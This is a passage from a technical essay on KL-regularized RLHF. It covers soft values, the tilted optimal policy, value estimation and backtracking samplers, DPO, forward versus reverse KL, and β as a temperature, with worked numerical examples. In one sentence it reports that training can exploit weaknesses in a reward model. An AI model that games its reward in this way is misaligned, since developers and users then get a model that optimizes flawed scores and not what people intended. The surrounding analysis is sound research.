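The proof adds up π*(y) over all responses that begin with s. The base probability of each one is π0(s), the probability of the opening, times the probability of the rest given that opening. The factor π0(s) comes out of the sum, and what remains is the base model's average of exp(r/β) over continuations, which is exp(V(s)/β). So the probability that a response from π* begins with s is

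π0(s) exp(V(s)/β) / Z.

Dividing this quantity for st by the same quantity for s gives the next-token probability. Z cancels, and the ratio of π0(st) to π0(s) is π0(t | s), which leaves the rule. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) also derives the distribution over complete responses from the rule. When we multiply the next-token probabilities along a complete response, the intermediate V terms cancel, leaving only r(y) − β ln Z in the exponent.

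The KL penalty splits as well. A response's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum of next-token log-ratios. Averaging over responses drawn from any policy π gives

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ Σ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π0(·|s) ) ],

where the sum runs over the partial responses that the policy passes through. Training can therefore charge the penalty token by token without changing the objective.

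This makes a second derivation possible, starting from the end of the response. At the last token, the model has to choose next-token probabilities that maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence at that token. By the Gibbs variational principle, the best achievable value is β ln Σ π0(t|s) exp(r(st)/β), which is V(s). That value then serves as the reward for the token before, and so on back to the prompt:

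V(s) = β ln Σ π0(t|s) exp(V(st)/β).

Exponentiating both sides gives Todorov's linear equation. *PITA* (2025), a method for steering a model while it generates, writes out this induction and describes the result as well established. The induction also shows that V(s) is the highest expected reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can obtain from s onward.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each either a or b. The base model writes a first with probability 0.8. After a, it writes a again with probability 0.9, and after b, it writes a or b with equal probability. Let β be 1.

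| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.72 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.388 |
| ab | 0.08 | 2 | 0.591 | 0.319 |
| ba | 0.10 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.147 |
| bb | 0.10 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.147 |

The products sum to Z = 1.855. The soft value after a is ln(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.39) = 0.494. After b it is exactly 1, because both endings have reward 1. At the empty response it is ln 1.855 = 0.618. The rule gives first-token probabilities of 0.8 × exp(0.494 − 0.618) = 0.707 for a and 0.2 × exp(1 − 0.618) = 0.293 for b. Adding the first two rows of the table also gives 0.707.

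After a, the optimal model writes b 45% of the time, up from 10%. After b, it still chooses evenly, because the choice doesn't affect the reward. The first token contributes 0.025 nats of KL divergence. The second contributes 0.408 nats after a and none after b, or 0.288 on average. The total, 0.313, matches the KL divergence between whole-response distributions, which is the average reward of 0.931 minus ln Z.

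### Why the average reward gives the wrong rule

Replacing V(st) with the average reward of the base model's continuations undervalues a in the example, because it assumes that the base model will finish the response. This average is 0.2 after a and 1 after b, which gives first-token probabilities of 0.642 and 0.358. The tuned model will finish the response instead, and by writing b more often it raises the average reward after a from 0.2 to 0.902, at a KL penalty of 0.408. The soft value after a is the difference, 0.494.

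The opposite mistake is to value each prefix by the highest reward reachable from it, which is 2 after a. This ignores the KL penalty for making the rare ending more likely.

| Value given to a prefix | After a (β = 1) | After b | Probability of starting with a, β = 1 | Same, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.2 | 1 | 0.642 | 0.001 |
| Soft value | 0.494 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.9999 |
| Best reachable reward | 2 | 1 | 0.916 | 0.99999 |

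At β = 1 the shortcut loses only about 0.01 of the objective J. At β = 0.1 the optimum almost always starts with a but the shortcut almost never does, and the shortcut's J is 0.84, compared with 1.75 for the optimum. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the soft value as interpolating between the other two measures as β changes. Zhang shows that for large β the soft value exceeds the average reward by about the variance of the reward divided by 2β.

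Zhang also traces the shortcut's error to the normalizers. Each next-token distribution has its own, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities multiplies their normalizers too. With soft values, they cancel to leave the single Z. With average rewards they don't, and the product equals π* only if the accumulated normalizers are the same for every response. In the example, they differ by a factor of 1.34 between responses starting with a and those starting with b, so the shortcut gives odds of a that are too low by that factor. Zhang's own training algorithm nevertheless targets the average-reward rule, applied relative to a recent version of the model, because the reward of a finished response is enough to estimate an average without a value network.

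The formula is correct here because it averages over tokens that the model itself chooses, but it makes an agent over-optimistic when the environment is random. In Zhang's example, a fair coin gives a reward of 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. At β = 1 the formula values the flip at 0.62, though no policy can average more than 0.5. The value of 0.62 would be correct if the model's own next token determined the reward and the base model gave each outcome probability 0.5. The best policy would then choose the winning token 73% of the time, with a KL penalty of 0.11, for a net value of 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62.

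### Estimating the soft value

Computing V exactly means summing over every way the response could continue. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with 24-token GPT-2 continuations, a one-token prefix has about 10¹⁰⁸ completions. Estimating V from a few sampled completions is unreliable for the same reason that estimating Z by sampling is. In the example, if we sampled ten continuations of a, all ten would give aa 35% of the time, and we would estimate V(a) as 0 instead of 0.494.

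Exact values would let us sample from π* with little compute. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty, et al., 2025) compares two rejection sampling methods. One drafts whole responses from the base model and keeps a few. The other uses V to accept or reject one proposed token at a time. If π* doubles the probability of each token in some 24-token response, the first method may need about 17 million drafts for each response it keeps, and the second about 48 token proposals.

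A popular way to approximate V is regression. The base model writes many responses, and a second network learns to predict the finished response's exp(r/β) from each prefix. Least-squares training moves the prediction toward the average label for that prefix, so with enough data and a flexible enough network it approaches exp(V/β). After the prefix a in the example, the label would be 1 with probability 0.9 and 7.39 with probability 0.1, which averages 1.64. Zhang suggests first subtracting an upper bound from the reward, so that every label lies between 0 and 1.

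If the labels are the rewards themselves, the same procedure learns the average reward. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a network this way, called a prefix scorer, and use it to adjust a frozen base model's token probabilities during generation. Their rule exactly maximizes a different objective, the average reward of the base model's continuations minus a weighted penalty on the KL divergence of the next token alone. They note that this tokenwise problem is more restrictive than the whole-response one. They also use the scorer to generate text in blocks, drawing K continuations of a fixed length, keeping the highest-scoring one and repeating. With a K up to ten times smaller, this reached the same reward as best-of-K, which draws K complete responses and keeps the best.

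Regression is noisy because most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so each is labeled with a single outcome. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) rules out sampling several continuations from every prefix because it would take too much computation, and instead fits the combined prediction over a response to its reward. This improved its value estimates, though the total doesn't determine each prefix's share. Another remedy uses the backward equation to train each prefix's value to agree with the values that follow it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies a version of this to RLHF, with soft values for individual token choices.

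The twist functions of Zhao and colleagues estimate exp(V/β) up to a constant. Training raises the estimate on prefixes of samples from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes to which the current estimate gives too much weight. Their sampler weights the finished responses by the true reward, so its estimate of Z is right on average however poor the twists are. Poor twists make that estimate more variable, so the sampler needs more parallel drafts.

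### How small errors add up

A sampler that uses its value estimates without correction at every step can produce a distribution far from π*, even when each estimate is close to the true value. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the base model chooses evenly among the letters a, b and c, and the target excludes every response containing c. The correct sampler then writes a and b equally often. If the estimate of exp(V/β) is 10% too high for every prefix ending in a, the sampler picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the target (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is then about 0.19 for responses of 100 letters and 0.55 for responses of 1,000 letters.

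In another example, the estimate is correct but arrives one token late. It is the same for every possible next token, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen, and the sampler reproduces the base model.

The remedy, an algorithm called VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens as it moves around the tree of partial responses. From s, it moves to st with a weight of π0(t|s) times the estimated exp(V/β) of st, and it deletes the last token with a weight equal to the estimate for s itself. In the long run, it then moves equally often in both directions between any two neighboring partial responses. The complete responses it visits are therefore distributed exactly as π*, provided that the weights at complete responses use the true reward. Errors at the intermediate steps only slow the process down. In the basic version with a guarantee, the running time grows with the cube of the response length,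 which would make it slow for long text.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested a faster variant, which stops at the first complete response, by having a 0.5-billion-parameter model write valid test cases for a Python function. The target was hard conditioning on validity. Over 20 runs, each with 1,000 valid outputs, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 without it, a gap of a little over two standard errors. The distribution of data types was slightly worse with backtracking (0.0172 against 0.0137), and the share of distinct outputs was about the same. Overall, backtracking gave a modest gain and generally required more computation.

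They also prove that errors don't build up in this way if the estimated values are consistent, meaning they are the exact soft values of some other reward. A separately trained value network may not be consistent, but the ratio between two language models always is, because each model's next-token probabilities sum to one.

### Soft values inside a trained model

Taking logarithms of the next-token rule gives

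β ln( π*(t|s) / π0(t|s) ) = V(st) − V(s).

The left side can be computed from the two models' probabilities alone. If training has reached π*, comparing the tuned model with the base model shows how much each token changed the log of the expected exponentiated reward under the base model. For the response ab in the example, the first token has a log-ratio of −0.124 and the second 1.506. They add up to 1.382, which is the reward of 2 minus ln Z.

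In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) apply this to models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns only from comparisons of whole responses. They inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The token log-ratios of their DPO-trained model, a tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, singled out the two errors and changed little elsewhere. They present this as a qualitative result. In a larger test, they searched for high-probability responses under the trained model, which in theory is the same as searching for a high reward net of the KL penalty. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15% on 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

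The log-ratios also explain why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. By Jensen's inequality, V(s) is at least the base model's average of V(st), so a token sampled from the base model lowers the soft value a little on average. In the example, the first token's log-ratio averages −0.023 over the base model's choices. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses alone, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that the DPO-trained model must then make those responses less likely on average.

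These token scores may be unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model has the optimal soft values for some reward, so its scores can always be read as soft values, even if that reward is not the intended one. Zhang stresses that the scores equal the true soft values when the fit is exact, which neural training may not achieve. The scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns a credit for each token during DPO training, and the top fifth of tokens by credit early in its test run overlapped with the final top fifth by only 33.6%.

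The soft value depends on the base model as well as the reward, because it averages over the base model's continuations. If the base model in the example followed a with b half the time, V(a) would be 1.43 instead of 0.494. This dependence affects methods that tune a small model and multiply a larger model's token probabilities by the small model's tuned-to-untuned ratio. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the ratio as a value function borrowed from the small model. Multiplying by it gives the larger model's optimum only to the extent that the two base models would continue the text in similar ways.

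### Flows instead of values

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) give the same rule in terms of unnormalized probability. The flow of a partial response s is the sum of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses y that begin with s, which equals π0(s) exp(V(s)/β). The optimal probability of the next token is the flow after that token divided by the flow before it. In the example, the flow is 1.855 at the start, with 1.311 going through a and 0.544 through b.

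*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) uses this to train a model to write the missing text between a given beginning and ending. The posterior has an ordinary likelihood, the probability a language model gives the ending. The training loss penalizes any difference between the flow at the end of a stretch of text and the flow at its start times the model's probabilities for the tokens in it. Because a response can stop at any point, the flow at a prefix is the reward for stopping there divided by the model's probability of stopping, so the method needs no separate value network. Here "reward" means the unnormalized probability, which includes π0. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which tests how well methods sample from a posterior, applies the loss to hard conditioning. It sets the reward of responses that fail the condition to 10⁻⁸ times their base probability instead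 of zero, because the loss takes the logarithm of every reward.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) enforces the balance only over the whole response, so the only extra quantity it needs is Z for each prompt. It estimates Z from several sampled responses to the same prompt instead of training a network to predict it. Zhang compares the whole-response and token-level losses. The whole-response loss adds up the errors along a response and squares the total, while the token-level loss squares each token's error before adding them. Both reach zero only at π*, if the network can represent it. The whole-response loss avoids estimating a soft value at every prefix, but it gives only one error per response, so when a long response fails, it doesn't show which token was responsible.

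## The 2022 argument that RLHF is variational inference

Researchers who train twist functions or flow networks choose π* as their target from the start. The developers of RLHF instead wrote down a reward and a penalty, and justified the penalty by its results. In 2022 Korbak and colleagues argued that these developers had been approximating a Bayesian posterior, which would make the penalty part of the inference, not an ad hoc addition. Their paper was not the only one to state the equivalence. Dymetman credits another 2022 paper, also with Korbak as first author, with a clean statement of it, and describes the Bayesian paper as a concurrent interpretation. The Bayesian paper adds an argument for thinking of the training as inference.

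### From reward to posterior

The argument starts from a distinction between a policy, which should pick the best action, and a generative model, which should capture a varied range of samples. Maximizing reward treats the language model as a policy and drives it toward its highest-scoring response. Better exploration would not help, because the optimum is the same even if training samples every sequence equally often. Korbak and colleagues cite cases of this degeneration in translation, summarization, story writing, dialogue and code generation, where text became less fluent, less varied and more repetitive.

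Some of that degeneration comes from the training process, not the objective. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Repeating the word earned nothing extra, yet the model learned to repeat it as often as possible. The base model restricted to texts containing "Paris" would also have earned the maximum reward, so the reward neither required repetition nor discouraged it. A KL penalty does discourage it, because among all policies that always score 1, the restricted base model has the smallest divergence from π0.

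The second premise is the identity J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), which makes maximizing J variational inference with π* as the posterior and J/β as the ELBO. (The paper's main text mistakenly speaks of minimizing this bound.) Expected reward alone cannot be rewritten this way, because it is linear in the probabilities and a KL divergence is not. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the KL penalty is to turn reward maximization into approximating a target distribution, and that this explains why the trained model stays fluent and varied.

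The identity can be read in either direction, though, so it does not show that inference is the more basic description. The penalty combines an entropy bonus, βH(π), with an extra reward term, β ln π0(y), that favors text likely under the base model. With the entropy bonus alone, maximizing the objective is already equivalent to minimizing a divergence from a target, exp(r/β) rescaled to sum to one. That would prevent collapse onto one response, but most strings of tokens are gibberish, and only the reward would keep them out. Fluency comes from the β ln π0 term, and including that term requires a separate reason to value the base model's distribution.

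### Prior, evidence and posterior

The paper's mapping is as follows, with the terms converted to the notation used here.

| Bayesian inference | KL-regularized training |
|---|---|
| Prior | Base model π0 |
| Unknown quantity | The response y |
| Observation | O = 1, "the model is optimal under r" |
| Likelihood | exp(r/β) |
| Posterior | Tilted optimum π* |
| Variational approximation | The network in training |

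Korbak and colleagues use the word "evidence" inconsistently. In the main text it means exp(r/β), which most statisticians would call the likelihood, and in the appendix it means the assumption that O = 1. They also define O as a fact about a whole language model, but the derivation needs only the formula for O's probability, which depends on the reward of a single response.

The paper's appendix has one case where the observation O = 1 is a real event, namely that the response y is inoffensive. The reward r(y) is the log probability of that event and β is 1, so the likelihood is the probability itself, and p(O = 1) is the chance that a random response from the base model is inoffensive. If the base model has only two possible replies, both equally likely, and a classifier rates them 90% and 30% likely to be inoffensive, their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. This is an ordinary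 use of Bayes' rule. A reward model trained on comparisons has no corresponding event.

### Choosing the target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues draw the practical lesson that modelling and inference should be separate tasks, an idea they take from probabilistic programming. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, and inference means sampling from it or something close to it.

Exponentiating a reward is one way to choose a target. Another is a strict rule, such as a dialogue system that must never swear. The target is then π0(y) b(y)/Z, where b(y) is 1 for a permitted response and 0 for a forbidden one. (The paper prints the definition the wrong way round, with b equal to 1 when the text contains a curse. Taken literally, it describes a model that swears in every response.)

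A developer can do inference either by training a network (the variational approach) or by leaving the base model unchanged and altering how it generates text, most simply through rejection sampling. Since both approaches can target the same π*, a developer could in principle use slow sampling to check that a proposed target captures the intended preferences before training a network.

The division also separates two kinds of failure, a target that doesn't express what people want and a model that doesn't reach the target. Korbak and colleagues list several causes of the first kind: training can exploit weaknesses in the reward model, crowdworkers may be biased toward certain varieties of language, and their preferences may not represent those of the general population. In the studies they cite, annotators agreed with one another about 70% of the time.

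However, the two failures can offset each other, so fixing one does not always help. In the earlier example, where the reward model gives C a reward of 4 instead of its true reward of 2, a model that reaches the mistaken target falls short of the true optimum by 0.474, while the untrained base model falls short by 0.209. A model with a tilt half as strong as the target's falls short by only 0.027, so better inference would make it worse.

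Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. They admit that it does not explain why reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it gives developers little help in choosing settings.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so there are two ways to measure how far a model π is from its target π*. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), averages over responses sampled from the model. The forward KL, KL(π*‖π), averages over responses sampled from the target. Each is zero only when π equals π*, so if the network can represent π*, minimizing either one gives π*.

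The two KL divergences favor different compromises when the network cannot represent π*. The reverse KL is large when the network produces outputs that are very rare under π*, and the forward KL is large when the network almost never produces an output that is common under π*. Suppose π* answers "New York" 49% of the time, "Los Angeles" 49%, and "New Angeles" and "Los York" 1% each, and the network has to choose the two words independently.

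| Model | New York | Los Angeles | Mixed-up names | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target π* | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Best forward fit | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| Best reverse fit | 95.3% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.67 | 2.96 |

The forward fit covers both cities but gets the name wrong half the time. The reverse fit nearly always produces a real city, but it is almost always the same one. (Favoring Los Angeles instead would score equally well.) A real language model conditions its second word on its first, so it wouldn't make this mistake, but the same kind of choice arises when fitting any network too limited to match its target.

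Dymetman's identity explains why the forward fit copies each word's 50% frequency but loses the connection between the two words. Models that choose the words independently form an exponential family, meaning that they all tilt the same base distribution using the same features, with different weights. The identity implies that the member of such a family closest to π* in forward KL is the one whose average features match those of π*. Here the features record each word separately, so their averages are the word frequencies.

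KL-regularized training minimizes the reverse KL, so the trained model can drop whole kinds of response that π* would keep. Treating training as inference therefore does not guarantee that it preserves diversity, even when π* is varied.

The choice of KL direction also depends on the target, although Korbak and colleagues describe the choice of posterior as independent of how one approximates it. A language model's last layer gives every token some positive probability. If the target strictly forbids swearing, the model still gives forbidden text some probability, so its reverse KL from the target is infinite, and training cannot make it finite. The forward KL stays finite because it averages over text from the target, which never includes forbidden text. To use reverse KL, a developer has to soften the ban into a large negative reward.

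Minimizing the forward KL seems to require samples from π*, but weighted samples from the base model will do:

KL(π*‖π) = constant − E_π0[ (exp(r(y)/β)/Z) ln π(y) ].

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, except that each response counts in proportion to exp(r/β). Fan calls it reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning and warns that a few responses may carry nearly all the weight. By the standard measure of effective sample size, 100 base-model responses in the A, B and C example are equivalent to about 58 from π* at β = 1 and about 5 at β = 0.2. Reinforcement learning draws new responses from the model as it improves, so high-reward responses become more common during training.

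### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues infer that KL-regularized training succeeds because it minimizes the divergence, not because it maximizes the reward. They base this on what they call a double dissociation, in which reinforcement learning without KL minimization leads to degenerate text, while KL minimization without reinforcement learning works well.

Their main example of the second half is generative distributional control (GDC), by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman. GDC defines a target distribution and minimizes the forward KL from it, and Korbak and colleagues report that its results are comparable to those of KL-regularized training. They correctly argue that GDC isn't reinforcement learning, because the average in the forward KL runs over π* and not over the model. If that average is reweighted to run over the model, each update looks like a reinforcement-learning step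 with π*(y)/π(y) as the reward. But the expected value of that "reward" is always 1, so training can't increase it.

Later experiments give the second half modest support. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula for π* and minimizes the forward KL with reward-weighted fine-tuning. It reports helpfulness and harmlessness scores averaging 7.16% above those of direct preference optimization (DPO). It also reports training more than five times faster than group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

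It is unclear, though, whether the method comes close to π*. Du and colleagues trained on an existing preference dataset, so the effective prior was the mix of responses in that dataset, not the base model. To estimate Z for a prompt, they also average over all the responses in a training batch, most of which answer other prompts, and multiply each term by the response's probability under the reference model. A response to another prompt normally has negligible probability given this one, so almost all of the estimate would come from the prompt's own response, whose reward would then cancel out of its weight. If the code follows the printed formula, the reward weighting may contribute little to the gains.

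Fan's 2026 paper treats several training methods as projections of one posterior. It compares them by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems under matched budgets and testing it on 256 validation problems.

| Training method | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83 |
| Supervised warm start only | 91 |
| GRPO | 97 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 100 |
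| Reward-weighted distillation | 106 |

The last three are statistically indistinguishable. The 95% interval for the gap between the best method and its strongest rival runs from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points, and Fan ran each method once. The result is consistent with these methods sharing a target, but methods with different targets could easily score this close.

Fan also compared the directions of the methods' weight updates by their cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. When responses were sampled close to the reference model, PPO and GRPO had a cosine of about 1.000 in all three runs. When they were not, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning had a cosine of only 0.1 to 0.2, even with responses sampled close to the reference model.

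Fan describes all of these methods as forward-KL projections, but by the identity for J, the penalized objective is a reverse KL. The direction of the divergence can't fully explain the low cosine, because the forward and reverse objectives have exactly parallel average gradients when the reward is 0 or 1 and the model is still equal to π0. Fan attributes the gap to the different granularity of the learning signals, but sampling noise or implementation details could also produce it.

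Later evidence fits the first half of the dissociation less well. Lambert shows a run in which GRPO trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with β = 0 and a verifiable reward. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert calls "a healthy shape". This is one run, and the curves do not measure variety, but they do not show the breakdown that the argument predicts.

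Two features of such training may account for this. A verifiable reward gives every correct answer the same score, so it doesn't push the model toward a single response. And PPO limits how far each update can move the model, which acts as a KL penalty even without an explicit one. When a reader raised the PPO point in online discussion of the 2022 argument, the reply was that methods which change the policy only a little can still be seen as updating a prior. But if any training that stays near its starting point counts as Bayesian, the success of such training is no evidence for the Bayesian account.

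The dissociation also cannot show that reward is unimportant, because π* depends on the reward. With a constant reward, π* is the base model. GDC likewise needs its constraints to define a target. The comparison can separate the target from the algorithm that approaches it.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and others introduced in 2023, uses the formula for π* in reverse. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with β times the policy's log-ratio to the base model, and fits the policy to the recorded choices. The result, in the form that Du and colleagues restate, is

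P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[ ln(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π0(y₂)) ])).

In the example at β = 1, the log-ratio is 1.441 for C and −0.559 for A. The difference is 2, the true gap in reward, so π* predicts that people prefer C to A 88% of the time.

DPO merges modelling with inference by using one network as both the reward model and the policy, so there is no separate target to inspect before training. It does not minimize either direction of KL divergence from π*, and it recovers π* only if the choices cover enough pairs and the fit is exact. If the labelers compared only A with B, a model that answers A 5.1% of the time, B 4.9% and C 90% would have almost the same ratio of A to B as π*, and would fit those choices as well as π* does. That model's J is −0.54, while the base model's is 0.35. The base model appears in the formula only through ratios for the responses that people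 compared, so it does not limit the probability of a response that nobody rated.

### Whether the prior deserves respect

The premise that a model should keep its variety drew objections when the argument appeared as a blog post. One commenter accepted the split between modelling and inference but held that training should often converge to zero entropy, because the best action is not random and a model should give whichever answer looks best given its beliefs. If users want ten different answers, the commenter argued, the reward should score each answer given the others. The commenter considered staying close to web text a hack, useful mainly for sustaining exploration and for changing the policy slowly enough that the reward model can keep up.

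Suppose a model assigns answer X a 60% chance of being right and answer Y a 40% chance, and the user can check answers. With one attempt, always answering X succeeds 60% of the time, while sampling in proportion to those probabilities succeeds 52% of the time. With two independent attempts, sampling succeeds 76% of the time, while always answering X still succeeds 60% of the time. But a model that knows it has two attempts can offer X and then Y and always succeed, so randomness helps here only because the model cannot coordinate its answers.

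Another commenter strongly disagreed and thought it very important that RLHF produce a conditional of the original distribution. The commenter argued that if people never learn to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a statement is true, staying close to existing data protects against training on bad feedback. And if the aim is a model that predicts the world well, the data distribution is the right target, and feedback should only select a part of it. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of a series on conditioning predictive models, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also treat KL-penalized training as a way to reach such a conditional.

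The defense of the 2022 paper in that discussion was that web text may already be roughly aligned with human preferences. A reward model would then only have to be accurate on text resembling web text, and the prior would supply the rest. Two further points in the defense were that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly, and that much of the disagreement was philosophical, because some people want a decision-maker that acts in the world, for which interactive settings matter most, while others want an oracle that models a distribution over texts.

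Part of the dispute is factual, though, because the weight the prior deserves depends on how reliable the reward is compared with the base model. If a checker can verify a proof, there is little reason for the model to keep producing wrong answers, but a reward model's score for an unusual essay calls for more caution. This supports a KL penalty as protection against reward errors, with or without a Bayesian interpretation. The defense based on web text is also weaker than it was, because developers have usually already tuned the reference model in RLHF to follow instructions.

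Training may not produce a conditional even when that is the goal. In the discussion under Hubinger and colleagues' work, a reader suggested that the penalty developers use is much weaker than a faithful update needs, as though the model had seen every example 50 times. The respondent agreed that KL-penalized training approximates a Bayesian update only in the limit, after enough steps to converge. Counting the evidence 50 times has the same effect as dividing β by 50, which in the example would take β from 1 to 0.02 and give C practically all the probability.

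## The KL coefficient as a temperature

The coefficient β determines how heavily the reward counts against the base model, because the tilt factor exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β. We can write the optimum as

π*(y) = π0(y) · [exp(r(y))]^(1/β) / Z,

where the base model always has a weight of 1 and the reward has a weight of 1/β. Korbak and colleagues call β a temperature, a name from statistical mechanics. It plays the part of Θ in Gibbs's ensembles, where a hot system spreads over states of many energies and a cold one settles into those with the lowest. Similarly, a large β leaves the base model almost unchanged, and a small β concentrates the probability on the highest rewards. Some papers use the letter β for the inverse temperature, 1/β in the notation here, as Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) do in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*.

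### Cooling the three-response example

| β | A (r = 0) | B (r = 1) | C (r = 2) | Average reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

As β falls, C gains probability throughout, while B gains at first and then loses. The derivative of ln π*(y) with respect to 1/β is r(y) minus the current average reward, so lowering β raises the probability of any response whose reward is above that average. B peaks at about 40% when β is 0.76, where the average reward reaches B's reward of 1.

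As β approaches zero, responses tied for the highest reward keep their base-model proportions. If B and C both had a reward of 2, B's probability would approach five sixths and C's one sixth. When β is exactly zero, however, any split between the two is equally good. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any positive β removes this ambiguity by selecting a unique optimum.

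The KL coefficient β differs from the sampling temperature that users of language models can often adjust, which rescales the model's own log-probabilities and involves no reward. Applied to whole responses, a sampling temperature of 0.5 would square the three base probabilities and renormalize them, giving response A a probability of 88%, whereas setting β to 0.5 gives it 13%.

### The price of a nat

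Instead of choosing β, a developer can set a KL budget K and look for the policy with the highest average reward whose divergence from π0 is at most K. The solution is again a tilted optimum, with β as the Lagrange multiplier of the budget. To see this, choose the β at which KL(π*‖π0) equals K. Any policy q within the budget then satisfies

E_q[r] = J(q) + β KL(q‖π0) ≤ J(π*) + βK = E_π*[r],

so none has a higher average reward than π*. In the example, a budget of 1.11 nats corresponds to β = 0.5, and the best achievable average reward is 1.38.

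The multiplier β is also the rate at which the average reward increases with the KL divergence along the family of tilted optima. At β = 0.5, an extra 0.01 nats of KL divergence adds about 0.005 to the average reward. In physics, temperature is likewise the rate at which energy changes with entropy.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) sets a budget for the average divergence over prompts. A single multiplier then applies to every prompt, so the optimum allocates divergence to the prompts where it adds the most reward. In the example, a budget above 3.0 nats has no effect, because always answering C earns the maximum reward within that limit. *ARES* (2025), a method for training multimodal reasoning models, treats the KL penalty as a "thinking budget". It finds the coefficient by dual ascent, which adjusts β much as Ziegler and colleagues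 did to hold a KL target.

### What a unit of reward is worth

Doubling every reward and doubling β leaves π* unchanged, because π* depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. We therefore can't interpret a coefficient of 0.02 without knowing the scale of the reward.

The Bradley–Terry model supplies a scale. Under it, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂, so a reward difference is a log-odds of preference. Substituting this into the ratio of two tilted probabilities gives

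π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] × [odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂]^(1/β).

In the example, the base model's odds of C against A are 1 to 14, and people prefer C by 7.39 to 1. At β = 1, the posterior odds are 7.39/14, or 0.53 to 1. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the preference odds, which makes C 3.9 times as likely as A.

The exponent becomes large at the coefficients that developers use. If people prefer one response to another by 2 to 1, the odds of the preferred response over the other are multiplied by 2 at β = 1, by 1,024 at β = 0.1 and by about 10¹⁵ at β = 0.02. At β = 0.1, this mild preference counts as much as ten independent observations that each favor the first response by 2 to 1.

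Statisticians call a posterior with an exponent on the likelihood a tempered posterior. They usually choose an exponent below 1 to give the data less weight when the model may be wrong or the observations are not independent. KL-regularized training with a small β instead overcounts the evidence. Replacing the log-likelihood with any score generalizes this further to a Gibbs posterior, which is Fan's name for π*.

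Bayes' rule prescribes an exponent of 1 for a true likelihood, but it doesn't determine the exponent for an arbitrary score, so someone has to choose it. The Bradley–Terry unit would single out β = 1 only if preference odds were a true likelihood ratio, which is doubtful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the scale of their reward was a convention. They write that there is "no good reason" to use the preference model's score directly as the reward, and that they did so because earlier work had.

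The unit's reliability also depends on how well the reward model is calibrated. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and always labeled its higher-scoring response as preferred. Small reward models trained on these noise-free labels were miscalibrated, so the researchers rescaled the small models' scores afterward using labels that included the large model's confidence.

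### Gaussian rewards

When the base model's rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, every quantity has a simple formula. Let their mean be μ and their variance σ². The average of exp(r/β) is then exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

ln Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²).

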